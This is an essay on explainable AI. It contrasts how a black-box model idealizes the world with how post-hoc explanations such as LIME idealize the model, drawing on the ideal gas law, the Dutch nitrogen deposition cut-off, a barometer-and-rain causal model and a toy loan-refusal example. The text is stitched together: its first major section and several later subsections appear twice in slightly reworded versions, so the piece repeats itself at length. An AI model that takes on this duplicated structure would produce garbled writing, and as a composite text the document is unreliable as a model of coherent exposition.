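# Explaining a model and explaining the world: why the two call for different idealizations

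## The two questions and what counts as an acceptable simplification

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. Banks, hospitals and laboratories rely on models that learned their behavior from data and may pass an input through millions of learned numbers to produce an output. People who receive an output often want to know why they got it. A patient whose chest scan is marked as diseased could be asking what in the image led the model to mark it, or what is going on in the patient's lungs. An explanation can correctly identify what the model responded to in the image and still mislead the patient about the lungs. Philosophers of science have recently tried to work out when and why this happens.

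*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black-box model as one whose inputs and outputs people can observe, while the mapping between them is unknown or too complex to follow. Researchers usually explain such a model, b, after training by building a second, simpler description of it, e, and leaving b unchanged. The description may be a small model that imitates b, a list of numbers giving each input's contribution to the output (a feature attribution), or a statement of which changes to the inputs would have changed the output (a counterfactual explanation). It has to differ from b, since an exact copy would be just as hard to follow. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, concludes that researchers must balance fidelity, or how well e matches b, against how easily people can understand e.

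b is itself a model of some part of the world, such as a disease, a borrower's finances, or tomorrow's weather. Call that part w. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) draw a chain that in these letters reads w ← b ← e, where each arrow points to the thing being approximated. Reliability measures how well b's predictions match the outcomes in w, and fidelity measures how well e approximates b. Neither compares e with w, and Oh and Jin argue that even perfect scores on both would not show that b works the way w does.

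Since e simplifies b, it gets some things about b wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this is reason enough to stop using black-box models where the stakes are high. In *SIDEs*, Emily Sullivan (2024) thinks falsity alone is not a good enough reason. Physics and biology are full of useful theories that scientists know are false in places, and most of these would have to be abandoned by the same standard. She therefore tries to separate harmless falsehoods from harmful ones, starting with two examples from outside machine learning.

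### A gas and a motorway

An idealization intentionally distorts something in a theory or model rather than merely omitting it. Sullivan gives the example of the London Underground map, which shows tangled, crooked tunnels as neat lines. The map deliberately misplaces the tunnels, and passengers use it to find their way.

Her scientific success story is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. It ties the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the number N of its particles (k is a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant). The law follows from a false assumption, namely that the particles do not interact. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out the derivation. Physicists begin with the partition function Z, a sum over every state the gas could be in, where a state of energy E counts with the weight exp(−E/kT). If no particle affects any other, each can sit anywhere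 in the container regardless of where the rest are. Every particle then contributes a factor V, and the sum takes the form

Z = V^N · f(T)^N

where f(T) depends on temperature alone. The pressure equals kT times the rate at which ln Z grows with volume. Volume enters ln Z only through the term N ln V, so that rate is N/V, and P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law.

Real particles do attract and repel one another. If physicists drop the false assumption, they get a longer equation, the virial expansion:

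PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The coefficient B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for triplets, and so on, and adding terms increases the precision without limit. Dropping every term after the 1 gives the ideal gas law. Whether this is acceptable depends on V. At low pressure, a given quantity of gas fills a large volume, and the extra terms approach zero. If B/V is one thousandth at some large volume, pair interactions shift the result by a tenth of a percent. If the same gas is then compressed to a hundredth of that volume at the same temperature, B/V rises to a tenth and C/V² grows ten-thousandfold. At that point physicists use another law, such as the van der Waals equation. The assumption that particles don't interact is equally false at low and high pressure, but it has less effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature when the pressure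 is low.

The failed example in Sullivan's pair comes from Dutch environmental policy. Nitrogen compounds from traffic, farms and industry settle on protected natural areas, and anyone who plans a new road, stable or factory has to calculate how much the project will add. The calculation tracked nitrogen from farms over long distances, but nitrogen from roads only up to 5 km. Sullivan describes the 5 km limit as a shortcut that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, took to save computation and later removed because it shifted blame from highways to farms.

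RIVM's own study of cut-off distances, *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen* (Roest, van der Maas and colleagues, 2021), gives a slightly different account. It describes the 5 km limit as a policy choice for permit calculations. The researchers saw no technical obstacle to calculating further, and RIVM's national monitoring followed road traffic across the whole country without any such limit. The example still holds with this correction. For a source near the ground that emits about 850 kg of nitrogen oxides a year, the deposit fell from 53 moles per hectare per year at 50 m to 0.03 at 5 km. A single hectare beyond the limit therefore receives next to nothing, but there are a great many such hectares. Only 6% of the nitrogen came down within 5 km, and it had to travel more than 250 km before half of it was deposited.

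So the cut-off hardly matters for finding where along a road the load is heaviest, but it removes nearly the whole answer if the question is how much the road adds to nature altogether, or how roads compare with farms. The permit system needed that second kind of answer. The Raad van State, the highest Dutch administrative court, took this up in a case about extending the A15 motorway near Arnhem. It announced in *Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren* (2021) that the minister had not properly explained why roads had a cut-off that livestock farms and shipping lacked, and that it was still unclear whether the calculations were complete.

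From 20 January 2022, the official calculator used a replacement cut-off of 25 km (Raad van State, 2023), which is also an idealization. Roest and colleagues had found no scientific ground for any single cut-off, and their figures suggest that the same distance captures different shares of different pollutants. Within 20 km, 27% of the ammonia from a low source had been deposited, compared with 11% of the nitrogen oxides. A later sensitivity analysis by RIVM found that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, the uncertainty in the calculated deposit declined over the first 50 to 150 km. This weakened the argument for stopping early because results become less reliable with distance. The Dutch are still arguing about where to stop. In November 2026, the cabinet set three conditions for introducing a different kind of limit, a minimum calculated deposit (Nieuwe Oogst, *Kabinet stelt drie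 voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens*, 2026).

### Keeping what makes a difference

Sullivan uses an account from the philosopher Michael Strevens to explain the difference between the gas and the motorway. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) holds that to explain an event is to describe its difference-makers, the causes that determine whether it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lays out his procedure for finding them. It starts with premises about the causes that together entail the event, in an order that follows the causal order. It then removes or weakens premises for as long as those left still entail the event, and what remains is the explanation.

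When a brick breaks a window, the brick's exact spin affects how the glass breaks and where each shard flies. The window would have broken without that exact spin, so an explanation of why it broke can leave the spin out. An explanation of why the shards landed in a particular pattern has to include it. Whether a factor makes a difference therefore depends on how we describe the event we are explaining, and Sullivan's later argument relies on this point.

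On Strevens's view, which philosophers call minimalist idealization, a good idealization therefore keeps the difference-makers and distorts only what makes no difference. Collisions between molecules influence a gas in endless small ways, but they make no difference to whether it obeys Boyle's law, the rule that pressure and volume vary inversely at constant temperature. A physicist may so assume that collisions don't happen. Strevens thinks this assumption is useful not only because it is simple, but also because readers who might have expected collisions to matter here can learn from it that they don't. Readers can learn this only if they recognize that the assumption is false. Sullivan remarks that the ideal gas law succeeds largely because its audience knows enough physics to see what is false in it. Many people who receive an explanation of a model from a bank or hospital, however, know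 very little about machine learning.

Philosophers disagree about whether the falsehood in an idealization does any good, and Doyle, Egan and colleagues call the ideal gas law arguably the central case in that dispute. Catherine Elgin holds that some "felicitous falsehoods" are central to scientific understanding. Angela Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that they help because they are false, since the world is so complex that an accurate description would obscure the pattern a person is trying to grasp. She notes that scientists still use the ideal gas law although they have more realistic treatments. Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the falsehood adds only convenience, by making the calculations easier and the picture more vivid. The virial expansion yields the same knowledge, that interactions are irrelevant at low density, without the false assumption, but it takes more work.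 They argue that vividness cannot be the valuable part, because illusions and prejudices can also be vivid. The continued use of the gas law does not refute them, since people also keep using what is convenient. But because human minds have to do the understanding, it is not obvious that understanding can be separated from convenience as cleanly as Sullivan and Khalifa would like.

This dispute has a limited effect on how we judge e. Potochnik keeps an accuracy requirement on explanations, and neither side would recommend the ideal gas law to someone working with a strongly compressed gas. The more practical problem is how to find out whether a given distortion is safe. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) describes how physicists do this by restoring some of the neglected detail and checking whether the result holds within a stated range of conditions. Niels Bohr's 1913 model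 of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativistic corrections, which refined the energy levels and reproduced Bohr's version for electrons much slower than light. Sommerfeld's theory still treated the proton as structureless, so physicists could learn where ignoring relativity was acceptable without having a complete description of the atom.

In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice doubts that a model's distortions can always be separated out in this way. He thinks many models distort their targets as wholes, including the difference-makers, and still explain, because systems with very different physical make-up can show the same large-scale behavior. If he is right, a factor-by-factor check will sometimes be impossible. Trained models look like hard cases on either view. Sullivan notes that they are complex, unlike the gas law,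 and that their builders did not start from theoretical assumptions with one equation for each process in the world. For b, there is usually no list of simplifying assumptions that a physicist could relax one by one.

### One rule, two targets

The gas law idealizes a part of the world, whereas e idealizes another model, b, which itself idealizes w. Sullivan therefore distinguishes two questions. The model-world question is "How do black-box ML models idealize some real-world phenomenon?", for instance how such a model idealizes the signs of a disease. The model-model question is "How do xAI methods idealize how a black-box ML model works?", for instance how a feature attribution idealizes how b reaches a decision. She says that work on XAI mainly concerns the model-model question, and she concludes that the two questions "require different idealizations and have different idealization standards".

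She supports that conclusion with the case of recourse, which is advice on how a person can get a different decision from b. A simpler example, involving a barometer and rain, shows the steps more clearly.

Falling air pressure tends to bring rain, and it also moves the needle of a barometer. Write D for the fall in pressure below its usual level (in hectopascals), R for the fall that the barometer shows, and M for the next day's rain in millimeters. Suppose that the weather in some town follows three equations:

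D := U₁

R := D

M := 0.5 × D + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects the pressure and the rain, and U₂ averages to zero. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. A structural causal model is a set of equations like this, with one for each variable that describes how its causes produce it. D is a confounder of R and M, a common cause that makes them rise and fall together although neither affects the other.

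If we train b to forecast rain from the barometer reading alone, with enough data it will learn to output 0.5 × R, and it will be reliable when we only observe R. On days when the barometer shows a fall of 10, b forecasts 5 mm, and it rains 5 mm on average. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, as when somebody opens the case and pushes the needle to 10. In the structural causal model, this replaces R := D with R := 10 and leaves the other two equations alone, so rain still depends on D. If the fall in pressure in this town averages 4 and somebody pushes the needle to 10 on randomly chosen days, the average rain on those days is 2 mm, but b still forecasts 5 mm.

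Strevens's rule allows an explanation to distort a factor only if that factor makes no difference to the thing to be explained. In the model-model question, the thing to be explained is b's output, the forecast, which depends only on R. An e that answers this question must therefore include R, but it may leave out air pressure entirely. It may even treat the needle as if it moved independently of the weather, because b would produce the same forecast for the same reading.

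For the model-world question, the thing to explain is the rain, an event in w. Rain changes with D, so an explanation of it has to keep the air pressure, but it may drop the barometer or pretend that the needle is stuck. The same rule, applied to the forecast and to the rain, therefore forbids in each case a distortion that it allows in the other. Treating the needle as independent of the pressure is a harmless idealization of b, but it removes the explanation from an account of why readings and rain go together.

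All of this can hold even when b is a good model and e describes it well. In the example, b forecasts as well as anyone could from that instrument, and "the forecast is half the reading" describes b with perfect fidelity. The argument depends on one factual premise, that the difference-makers for b's output can differ from those for w. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that they are the same. It adjusts b until its predictions match the outcomes, and a proxy for a cause works as well for this as the cause itself, as long as the two vary together.

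Sometimes one explanation answers both questions. If b's input is the pressure itself, "half the fall in pressure" describes both the forecast and what produces the rain. Sullivan allows for this but sets a considerably higher bar for such an explanation, because it has to identify the difference-makers for both the model's output and the phenomenon. Knowing that it does so for one is no evidence that it does so for the other.

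I think the argument would work with a weaker assumption than Strevens's. Sullivan adopts his account only as a working hypothesis, and she discusses an alternative in which scientists keep several incompatible models of one thing, each with its own distortions, the way chemists use two different theories of the chemical bond.

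## The two questions and what counts as an acceptable simplification

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. Banks, hospitals and laboratories rely on models trained on data, and such a model may pass an input through millions of learned numbers to produce an output. The people who receive an output often want to know why they got it. A patient whose chest scan a model flags as diseased could be asking what in the image led the model to flag it, or what is going on in their lungs. An explanation that correctly identifies what in the image led to the flag can still mislead the patient about their lungs, and philosophers of science have recently tried to work out when and why this happens.

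*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black-box model as one whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose mapping between the two is unknown or too complex to follow. Researchers usually explain such a model, b, after training by leaving it unchanged and building a second, simpler description of it, e. This description can be a small model that imitates b, a list of numbers giving each input's contribution to the output (a feature attribution), or a statement of which changes to the inputs would have changed the output (a counterfactual explanation). In every case e has to differ from b, since an exact copy would be just as hard to follow. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, concludes that researchers must balance fidelity, meaning how well e matches b, against how easily people can understand e.

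b is itself a model of some part of the world, w, such as a disease, a borrower's finances, or tomorrow's weather. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, draw the arrangement as a chain, which in these letters is w ← b ← e. Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. Reliability measures how well b's predictions match the outcomes in w, and fidelity measures how well e approximates b. Neither measure compares e with w, and Oh and Jin argue that even perfect scores on both would not show that b works the way w works.

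Since e simplifies b, it gets some things about b wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this is reason enough to stop using black-box models where the stakes are high. Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, thinks inaccuracy alone is not reason enough. The natural sciences are full of useful theories that scientists know are false in places, and the same reasoning would rule those out too. She therefore sets out to separate harmless falsehoods from harmful ones, starting with two examples from outside machine learning.

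### A gas and a motorway

An idealization is an intentional distortion in a theory or model, which goes further than leaving things out. Sullivan's example is the London Underground map, which shows tangled, crooked tunnels as neat lines. The tunnels' positions on the map are deliberately wrong, but passengers can still use it to find their way.

Her scientific success story is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. It ties the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the number N of its particles (k is a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant). The law follows from a false assumption, namely that the particles do not interact. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out the derivation. Physicists begin with the partition function Z, a sum over every state the gas could be in, where a state of energy E counts with the weight exp(−E/kT). If no particle affects any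 other, each can sit anywhere in the container regardless of where the rest are. Every particle then contributes a factor V, and the sum takes the form

Z = V^N · f(T)^N

where f(T) depends on temperature alone. The pressure equals kT times the rate at which ln Z grows with volume. Volume enters ln Z only through the term N ln V, so that rate is N/V, and P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law.

Real particles do attract and repel one another. If physicists drop the false assumption, they get a longer equation, the virial expansion:

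PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The coefficient B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for triplets, and so on, and more terms give more precision. Without the terms after the 1, the equation is the ideal gas law. Whether physicists can drop those terms depends on V. At low pressure, a given quantity of gas fills a large volume, and the extra terms approach zero. If B/V is one thousandth, for example, pair interactions shift the result by a tenth of a percent. Compressing the same gas to a hundredth of that volume, at the same temperature, raises B/V to a tenth and multiplies C/V² by ten thousand. At that point physicists use another law, such as the van der Waals equation. The assumption that particles don't interact is as false at low pressure as at high pressure, but at low pressure it has little effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature.

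Of Sullivan's two examples, the failure comes from Dutch environmental policy. Nitrogen compounds from traffic, farms and industry settle on protected natural areas, and anyone who plans a new road, stable or factory has to calculate how much the project will add. The calculation tracked nitrogen from farms over long distances but nitrogen from roads for only 5 km. Sullivan describes the limit as a shortcut that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, took to save computation. She says it was later dropped because it blamed farms too much and highways too little.

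In RIVM's own study of cut-off distances, *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen*, Roest, van der Maas and colleagues (2021) describe the 5 km limit a little differently, as a policy choice for permit calculations. They saw no technical obstacle to calculating further, and RIVM's national monitoring followed road traffic across the whole country without such a limit. The example still holds, and the study's figures make it more useful. For a source near the ground that emits about 850 kg of nitrogen oxides a year, deposition fell from 53 moles per hectare per year at 50 m to 0.03 at 5 km. Each hectare beyond the limit therefore receives very little, but there are a great many of them. Only 6% of the nitrogen came down within 5 km, and it took more than 250 km for half of it to come down.

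The cut-off hardly affects the answer if the question is where along a road the load is heaviest. But it leaves out most of the answer if the question is how much the road adds to nature altogether, or how roads compare with farms, and permits depended on that fuller answer. For farms and factories, the calculation continued until the deposit fell below 0.005 moles per hectare per year. This source still deposits 0.03 at 5 km, which is six times as much. The Raad van State, the highest Dutch administrative court, considered this difference in a case about extending the A15 motorway near Arnhem. In *Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren* (2021), the court announced that the minister had not given a good explanation for applying a cut-off to roads but not to livestock farms or shipping, and that it remained unclear whether the calculations were complete.

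From 20 January 2022, the official calculator used a replacement cut-off of 25 km, according to the Raad van State (2023). That is an idealization too. Roest and colleagues had found no scientific basis for any single cut-off, and their figures suggest that the same distance captures different shares of different pollutants: within 20 km, 27% of the ammonia from a low source had come down, against 11% of the nitrogen oxides. A later sensitivity analysis by RIVM found that the uncertainty in the calculated deposit declined over the first 50 to 150 km, contrary to what the researchers had expected. This weakened the argument for stopping early because the results become less reliable with distance. The Dutch are still arguing about where to stop. In November 2026 the cabinet set three conditions for introducing a different kind of limit, a minimum calculated deposit, according to Nieuwe Oogst's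 *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026).

### Keeping what makes a difference

Sullivan borrows an account of explanation from the philosopher Michael Strevens to say what separates the gas from the motorway. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) holds that to explain an event is to describe only its difference-makers, the causes that decide whether it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lays out his procedure for finding them. It starts with premises about the causes that together entail the event, arranged in causal order. A premise is removed or weakened whenever the event would still follow from what is left. The explanation is what remains when no premise can be removed or weakened further.

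When a brick breaks a window, the brick's exact spin affects how the glass breaks and where each shard flies. The window would have broken without that exact spin, so an explanation of why it broke can leave the spin out, but an explanation of why the shards landed in just this pattern must include it. Whether a factor makes a difference therefore depends on how one describes the event to be explained, and Sullivan's later argument relies on this point.

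On Strevens's view, which philosophers call minimalist idealization, a good idealization keeps the difference-makers and distorts only what makes no difference. Collisions between molecules influence a gas in many small ways, but they make no difference to whether it obeys Boyle's law, the rule that pressure and volume vary inversely at constant temperature. A physicist may therefore assume that collisions don't happen. Strevens thinks this assumption simplifies the explanation and also helps readers who might have expected collisions to matter learn that they don't. Readers can learn this only if they know the assumption is false. Sullivan remarks that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to recognize what is false in it, but many people who receive an explanation from a bank or hospital know very little about machine learning.

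Philosophers disagree about whether the falsehood in an idealization itself contributes to understanding, and Doyle, Egan and colleagues call the ideal gas law arguably the main case in that dispute. Catherine Elgin holds that "felicitous falsehoods" are central to scientific understanding. Angela Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that they help because they are false, since the world is so complex that an accurate description would obscure the pattern a person is trying to grasp. She points out that scientists still use the ideal gas law although more realistic treatments are available. Sullivan and Khalifa argue instead that the virial expansion yields the same knowledge, that interactions are irrelevant at low density, without the false assumption, though it takes more work. On their view, the falsehood adds only convenience, by making the calculations easier and the picture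 more vivid. They argue that vividness cannot be the valuable part, because the products of illusion and bias can be vivid too. The continued use of the gas law does not refute them, since scientists might keep using it because it is convenient. But it is not obvious that understanding can be separated from convenience as cleanly as they would like, since what people can understand may depend on what they find easy to work with.

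This dispute matters less for judging e than it might seem, because Potochnik keeps an accuracy requirement on explanations, and neither side would recommend the ideal gas law for a strongly compressed gas. The more practical problem is finding out whether a given distortion is safe. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, describe one way physicists do this, by putting some of the neglected detail back and checking whether the result holds within a stated range of conditions. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativistic corrections, which refined the energy levels and reduced to Bohr's version for electrons much slower than light. Sommerfeld's theory still treated the proton as structureless, so physicists could learn where ignoring relativity was acceptable without a complete description of the atom.

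Rice, in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, doubts that a model's distortions can always be separated in this way. In his view, some models distort their whole target, including the difference-makers, and still explain, because systems with very different physical make-up can show the same large-scale behavior. If he is right, a factor-by-factor check will sometimes be impossible. Trained models look like hard cases on either view. Sullivan notes that they are complex, unlike the gas law, and that their builders did not start from theoretical assumptions with equations that represent the processes in the world. A trained model usually has no list of simplifying assumptions that a physicist could relax one by one.

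### One rule, two targets

The gas law idealizes a part of the world, whereas e idealizes another model, b, which in turn idealizes w. Sullivan therefore distinguishes two questions. The model-world question is "How do black-box ML models idealize some real-world phenomenon?", for instance how such a model idealizes the signs of a disease. The model-model question is "How do xAI methods idealize how a black-box ML model works?", for instance how a feature attribution idealizes the process that leads b to a decision. She says that work on XAI mainly concerns the model-model question. She concludes that the two questions "require different idealizations and have different idealization standards".

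She supports that conclusion with the case of recourse, which is advice on what a person can do to get a different decision from b. The example of a barometer and rain is simpler and shows the steps more plainly.

Falling air pressure tends to bring rain, and it also moves the needle of a barometer. Write D for the fall in pressure below its usual level (in hectopascals), R for the fall that the barometer shows, and M for the next day's rain in millimeters. Suppose that the weather in some town follows three equations:

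D := U₁

R := D

M := 0.5 × D + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects the pressure and the rain, and U₂ averages to zero. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the other way round. A structural causal model is a set of equations like these, one for each variable, showing how its causes produce it. D is a confounder of R and M, a common cause that makes the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other.

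If we train b to forecast rain from the barometer reading alone, with enough data it will learn to output 0.5 × R and will be reliable. On days when the barometer shows a fall of 10, b forecasts 5 mm of rain, and the average rainfall is 5 mm. We learn this relationship by observing R. An intervention instead sets a variable to a value from outside, as when somebody opens the barometer's case and pushes the needle to 10. In the structural causal model, this replaces R := D with R := 10 and leaves the other two equations unchanged, so rain still depends on D. If the fall in pressure in this town averages 4 and somebody pushes the needle on randomly chosen days, the average rainfall on those days is 2 mm, but b still forecasts 5 mm.

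Strevens's rule allows an explanation to distort a factor only if that factor makes no difference to what is being explained. For the model-model question, that is b's forecast, which depends only on R. An e that answers this question must therefore include R, but it may leave out air pressure. It may even treat the needle as if it moved independently of the weather, because b would produce the same forecast for the same reading.

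For the model-world question, we are explaining an event in w, the rain, which changes with D. An explanation of the rain has to include the air pressure, but it may leave out the barometer or pretend that the needle is stuck. Under the same rule, an explanation of the forecast has to include the barometer and its moving needle, but it may pretend that the air pressure never changes. That pretence makes e no worse as a description of b, but it would remove the main cause from an explanation of the rain.

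The argument holds even if b is a good model and e describes it well. In the example, b forecasts as well as anyone could from that instrument, and "the forecast is half the reading" describes b with perfect fidelity. The argument's one factual premise is that the difference-makers for b's output can differ from those for w. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that they are the same. It adjusts b until its predictions match the outcomes, and a proxy for a cause predicts those outcomes as well as the cause does, as long as the two vary together.

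Sometimes the two explanations are the same. If b takes the pressure itself as its input, "half the fall in pressure" describes both the forecast and what produces the rain. Sullivan allows that one explanation may serve both purposes, but she holds it to a considerably stricter standard because it has to pick out the difference-makers for both the model and the world.

The argument does not require Strevens's account, which Sullivan adopts only as a working hypothesis. She also discusses an alternative in which scientists keep several models of one thing, each with its own distortions, the way chemists use two incompatible theories of the chemical bond. Any account that judges a distortion by what it does to some target will yield two standards when there are two targets. Potochnik ties good idealizations to the interests of the people who want the explanation, and somebody debugging b has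 different interests from somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella.

### Two senses of "model-world"

Sullivan uses the phrase "model-world" for how b idealizes w when she states the question, but for "the relationship between model features and the world" when she discusses recourse. The second use concerns, in particular, whether changing a feature has real causal effects.

As an idealization of the weather, b treats rain as though it depended on a barometer's needle. This is acceptable for forecasting as long as nobody touches the instrument, but moving the needle does not change the rain. Someone told only that b "does well on the model-world question" could take this to mean either that the needle predicts rain or that moving it changes the rain.

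The two questions also need different evidence. A record of b's forecasts on new days, preferably in new towns, helps us judge how well b stands in for the weather. We can't learn from it what would happen if somebody pushed the needle, unless somebody has pushed it or knows the structural causal model from elsewhere. Sullivan thinks recourse needs such a model, at least an idealized one, and she calls these models far from attainable because they require a link to causal facts outside b. The model-model question is much easier to investigate. Anyone with access to b can feed it a reading of 10, then a reading of 11, and compare the forecasts. This is also an intervention, but only on b's input, so repeating it teaches us nothing about rain.

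Oh and Jin keep Sullivan's name for the link between b and w but reject "model-model", her name for the link between e and b. They object that it uses "model" in two ways. The black box is a model of the phenomenon, while the explanation is a model of the black box, one step further from the world. Calling both simply "models" hides this difference and invites people to read e as another candidate model of w. They prefer "model-of-model", a term from the philosopher Will Fleisher, because the "of" shows which is a model of which. Both names refer to the same link, but the confusion they worry about is easy to fall into. "The forecast is half the barometer reading" is a true statement about b. Replacing "forecast" with "rain" makes it look like a law of weather, but that law would fail if somebody pushed the barometer's needle.

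## A loan refusal explained by a simple stand-in model

A forecast that is half the barometer reading needs no stand-in because anyone can follow it, but credit models are harder to follow. Pratama and Tseng (2026) built one for *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that combines 1,650 decision trees with a neural network. A second, smaller network merges their outputs into one probability that the applicant will default. Nobody can tell why an applicant was refused by inspecting a model this complex.

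An applicant it turns down may still ask why. This is the model-model question in its simplest form, because the answer depends only on what b does with the application. Whether high debt really leads people to default is a fact about w, so it doesn't affect the answer.

### How LIME builds an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), now one of the most widely used ways to explain a single output. "Local" means that e only has to match b near the case in question. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any b that accepts inputs and returns outputs, whatever is inside it.

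LIME starts from the application x that b refused and makes many altered copies of it, for instance with a different credit score, debt total or salary. It runs b on every copy and records the outputs. Each copy z then gets a weight for its closeness to x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is the distance between z and x, and the analyst chooses the width σ. A small σ makes the weights fall off quickly, so that only near-identical applications count. Finally, LIME fits a linear model e, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. It picks the numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

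Σ π(z) · (b(z) − e(z))²

To keep e readable, the analyst also limits how many features may have a nonzero number. Those numbers are the explanation, and the applicant may see them as a bar chart.

A made-up bank with a very simple b shows what comes out. This b refuses an applicant if debt is high, or if income is low and the postcode is P. Write d = 1 for high debt, i = 1 for low income and p = 1 for postcode P, with 0 otherwise, and let b = 1 stand for a refusal. There are eight possible applications. If LIME tries each of them once and weights them equally, the best linear fit is

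e = 0.75d + 0.25i + 0.25p

The 0.75 is the difference between two refusal rates, since b refuses all four kinds of applicant with high debt but only one of the four kinds with low debt. For income, and likewise for postcode, the rates are three in four and two in four, a difference of 0.25. If the analyst allows only one feature, LIME keeps debt and returns e = 0.25 + 0.75d. This is above one half exactly when debt is high, so the bank can state it as "refused because of high debt".

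Equal weights are a simplification, and weighting the copies by closeness can change the answer a lot. Take an applicant with low debt, low income and postcode P, whom b refuses because of the income and the postcode together. Suppose the analyst chooses σ so that each altered item halves a copy's weight. The fit then gives debt 0.56, and income and postcode 0.44 each. Debt has the largest number, although this person's debt is low and did not contribute to the refusal. If the analyst instead chooses σ so that each altered item cuts the weight to a tenth, debt falls to 0.17 and the other two rise to 0.83, although b and the applicant are unchanged.

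### What a linear model distorts

In the bank's model b, postcode affects the decision only for applicants with low debt and low income. A linear model can't represent this interaction, so the equal-weight e adds 0.25 to the score of every applicant with postcode P. An applicant with high debt, low income and postcode P scores 1.25, although b scores a refusal as 1.

Linear models also have trouble with curvature, where the effect of a change depends on its size. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) illustrates both problems with someone who believes an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Hearing that it has three wings won't change their mind, since it could have lost one, but hearing that it has two may convince them that it is a fly. They will believe it is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings. A linear model can't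 describe this reasoning because it gives the number of wings a single weight.

Features also depend on one another in the world. People with high salaries tend to have higher credit limits, but LIME can alter the salary and leave the limit alone, so some of its copies have combinations of values that real applicants rarely have. This is less serious than it sounds for the model-model question. Sullivan allows an explanation of b to ignore such dependence, especially if b ignores it too. Deciding what to compare a salary with is harder. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a loan model can't run without a valid salary, so switching the salary "off" means substituting another one, and it is unclear which. The same difficulty arises with Shapley values, another way of dividing an output among the inputs.

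By design, LIME gives almost no weight to cases far from x. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such explanations to Newtonian physics, which engineers can rely on because they know where it stops working. A person who receives e without knowing its limits may mistake it for a description of b as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that even close to x, a faithful linear explanation may not exist if b is highly non-linear there, although LIME can estimate and report how good the fit is.

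### Whether a false explanation can still explain

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong." If e matched b perfectly, she argues, the bank could discard b and use e, so any e worth having alongside b must be inaccurate somewhere. If e agrees with b 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

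Rudin thinks a second problem is more important. The stand-in model e can reproduce the original model b's outputs almost perfectly and still use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call most such explanations "summaries of predictions", because they show how outputs vary with features, not how b computes them.

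Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this kind of criticism the rationalization objection, after the way people invent respectable reasons for what they have already done. He reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

- P1: e doesn't compute the same function as b.
- P2: e is imperfectly accurate about b.
- P3: if both of these hold, e probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding of b.

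Fleisher accepts P1 and P2 and rejects P3, because the ideal gas law would fail the same test. He argues that LIME's falsehoods serve three purposes that idealizations serve in science. They make the explanation simple enough to grasp. They flag what doesn't matter, by setting its number to zero or, in an image, graying it out. And they focus attention on one causal pattern among many, even if that means leaving out things that make a difference. His example of the third purpose is a model of why vampire bats share food, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how bats evolve, but biologists leave them out to see the long-run benefit of returning favors.

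An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues gives his view some support. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call an animal a wolf if the background was snowy. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. So most of these students learned something true about b from an inaccurate e. But they had the training to know what a spurious correlation is, and the classifier had one large flaw.

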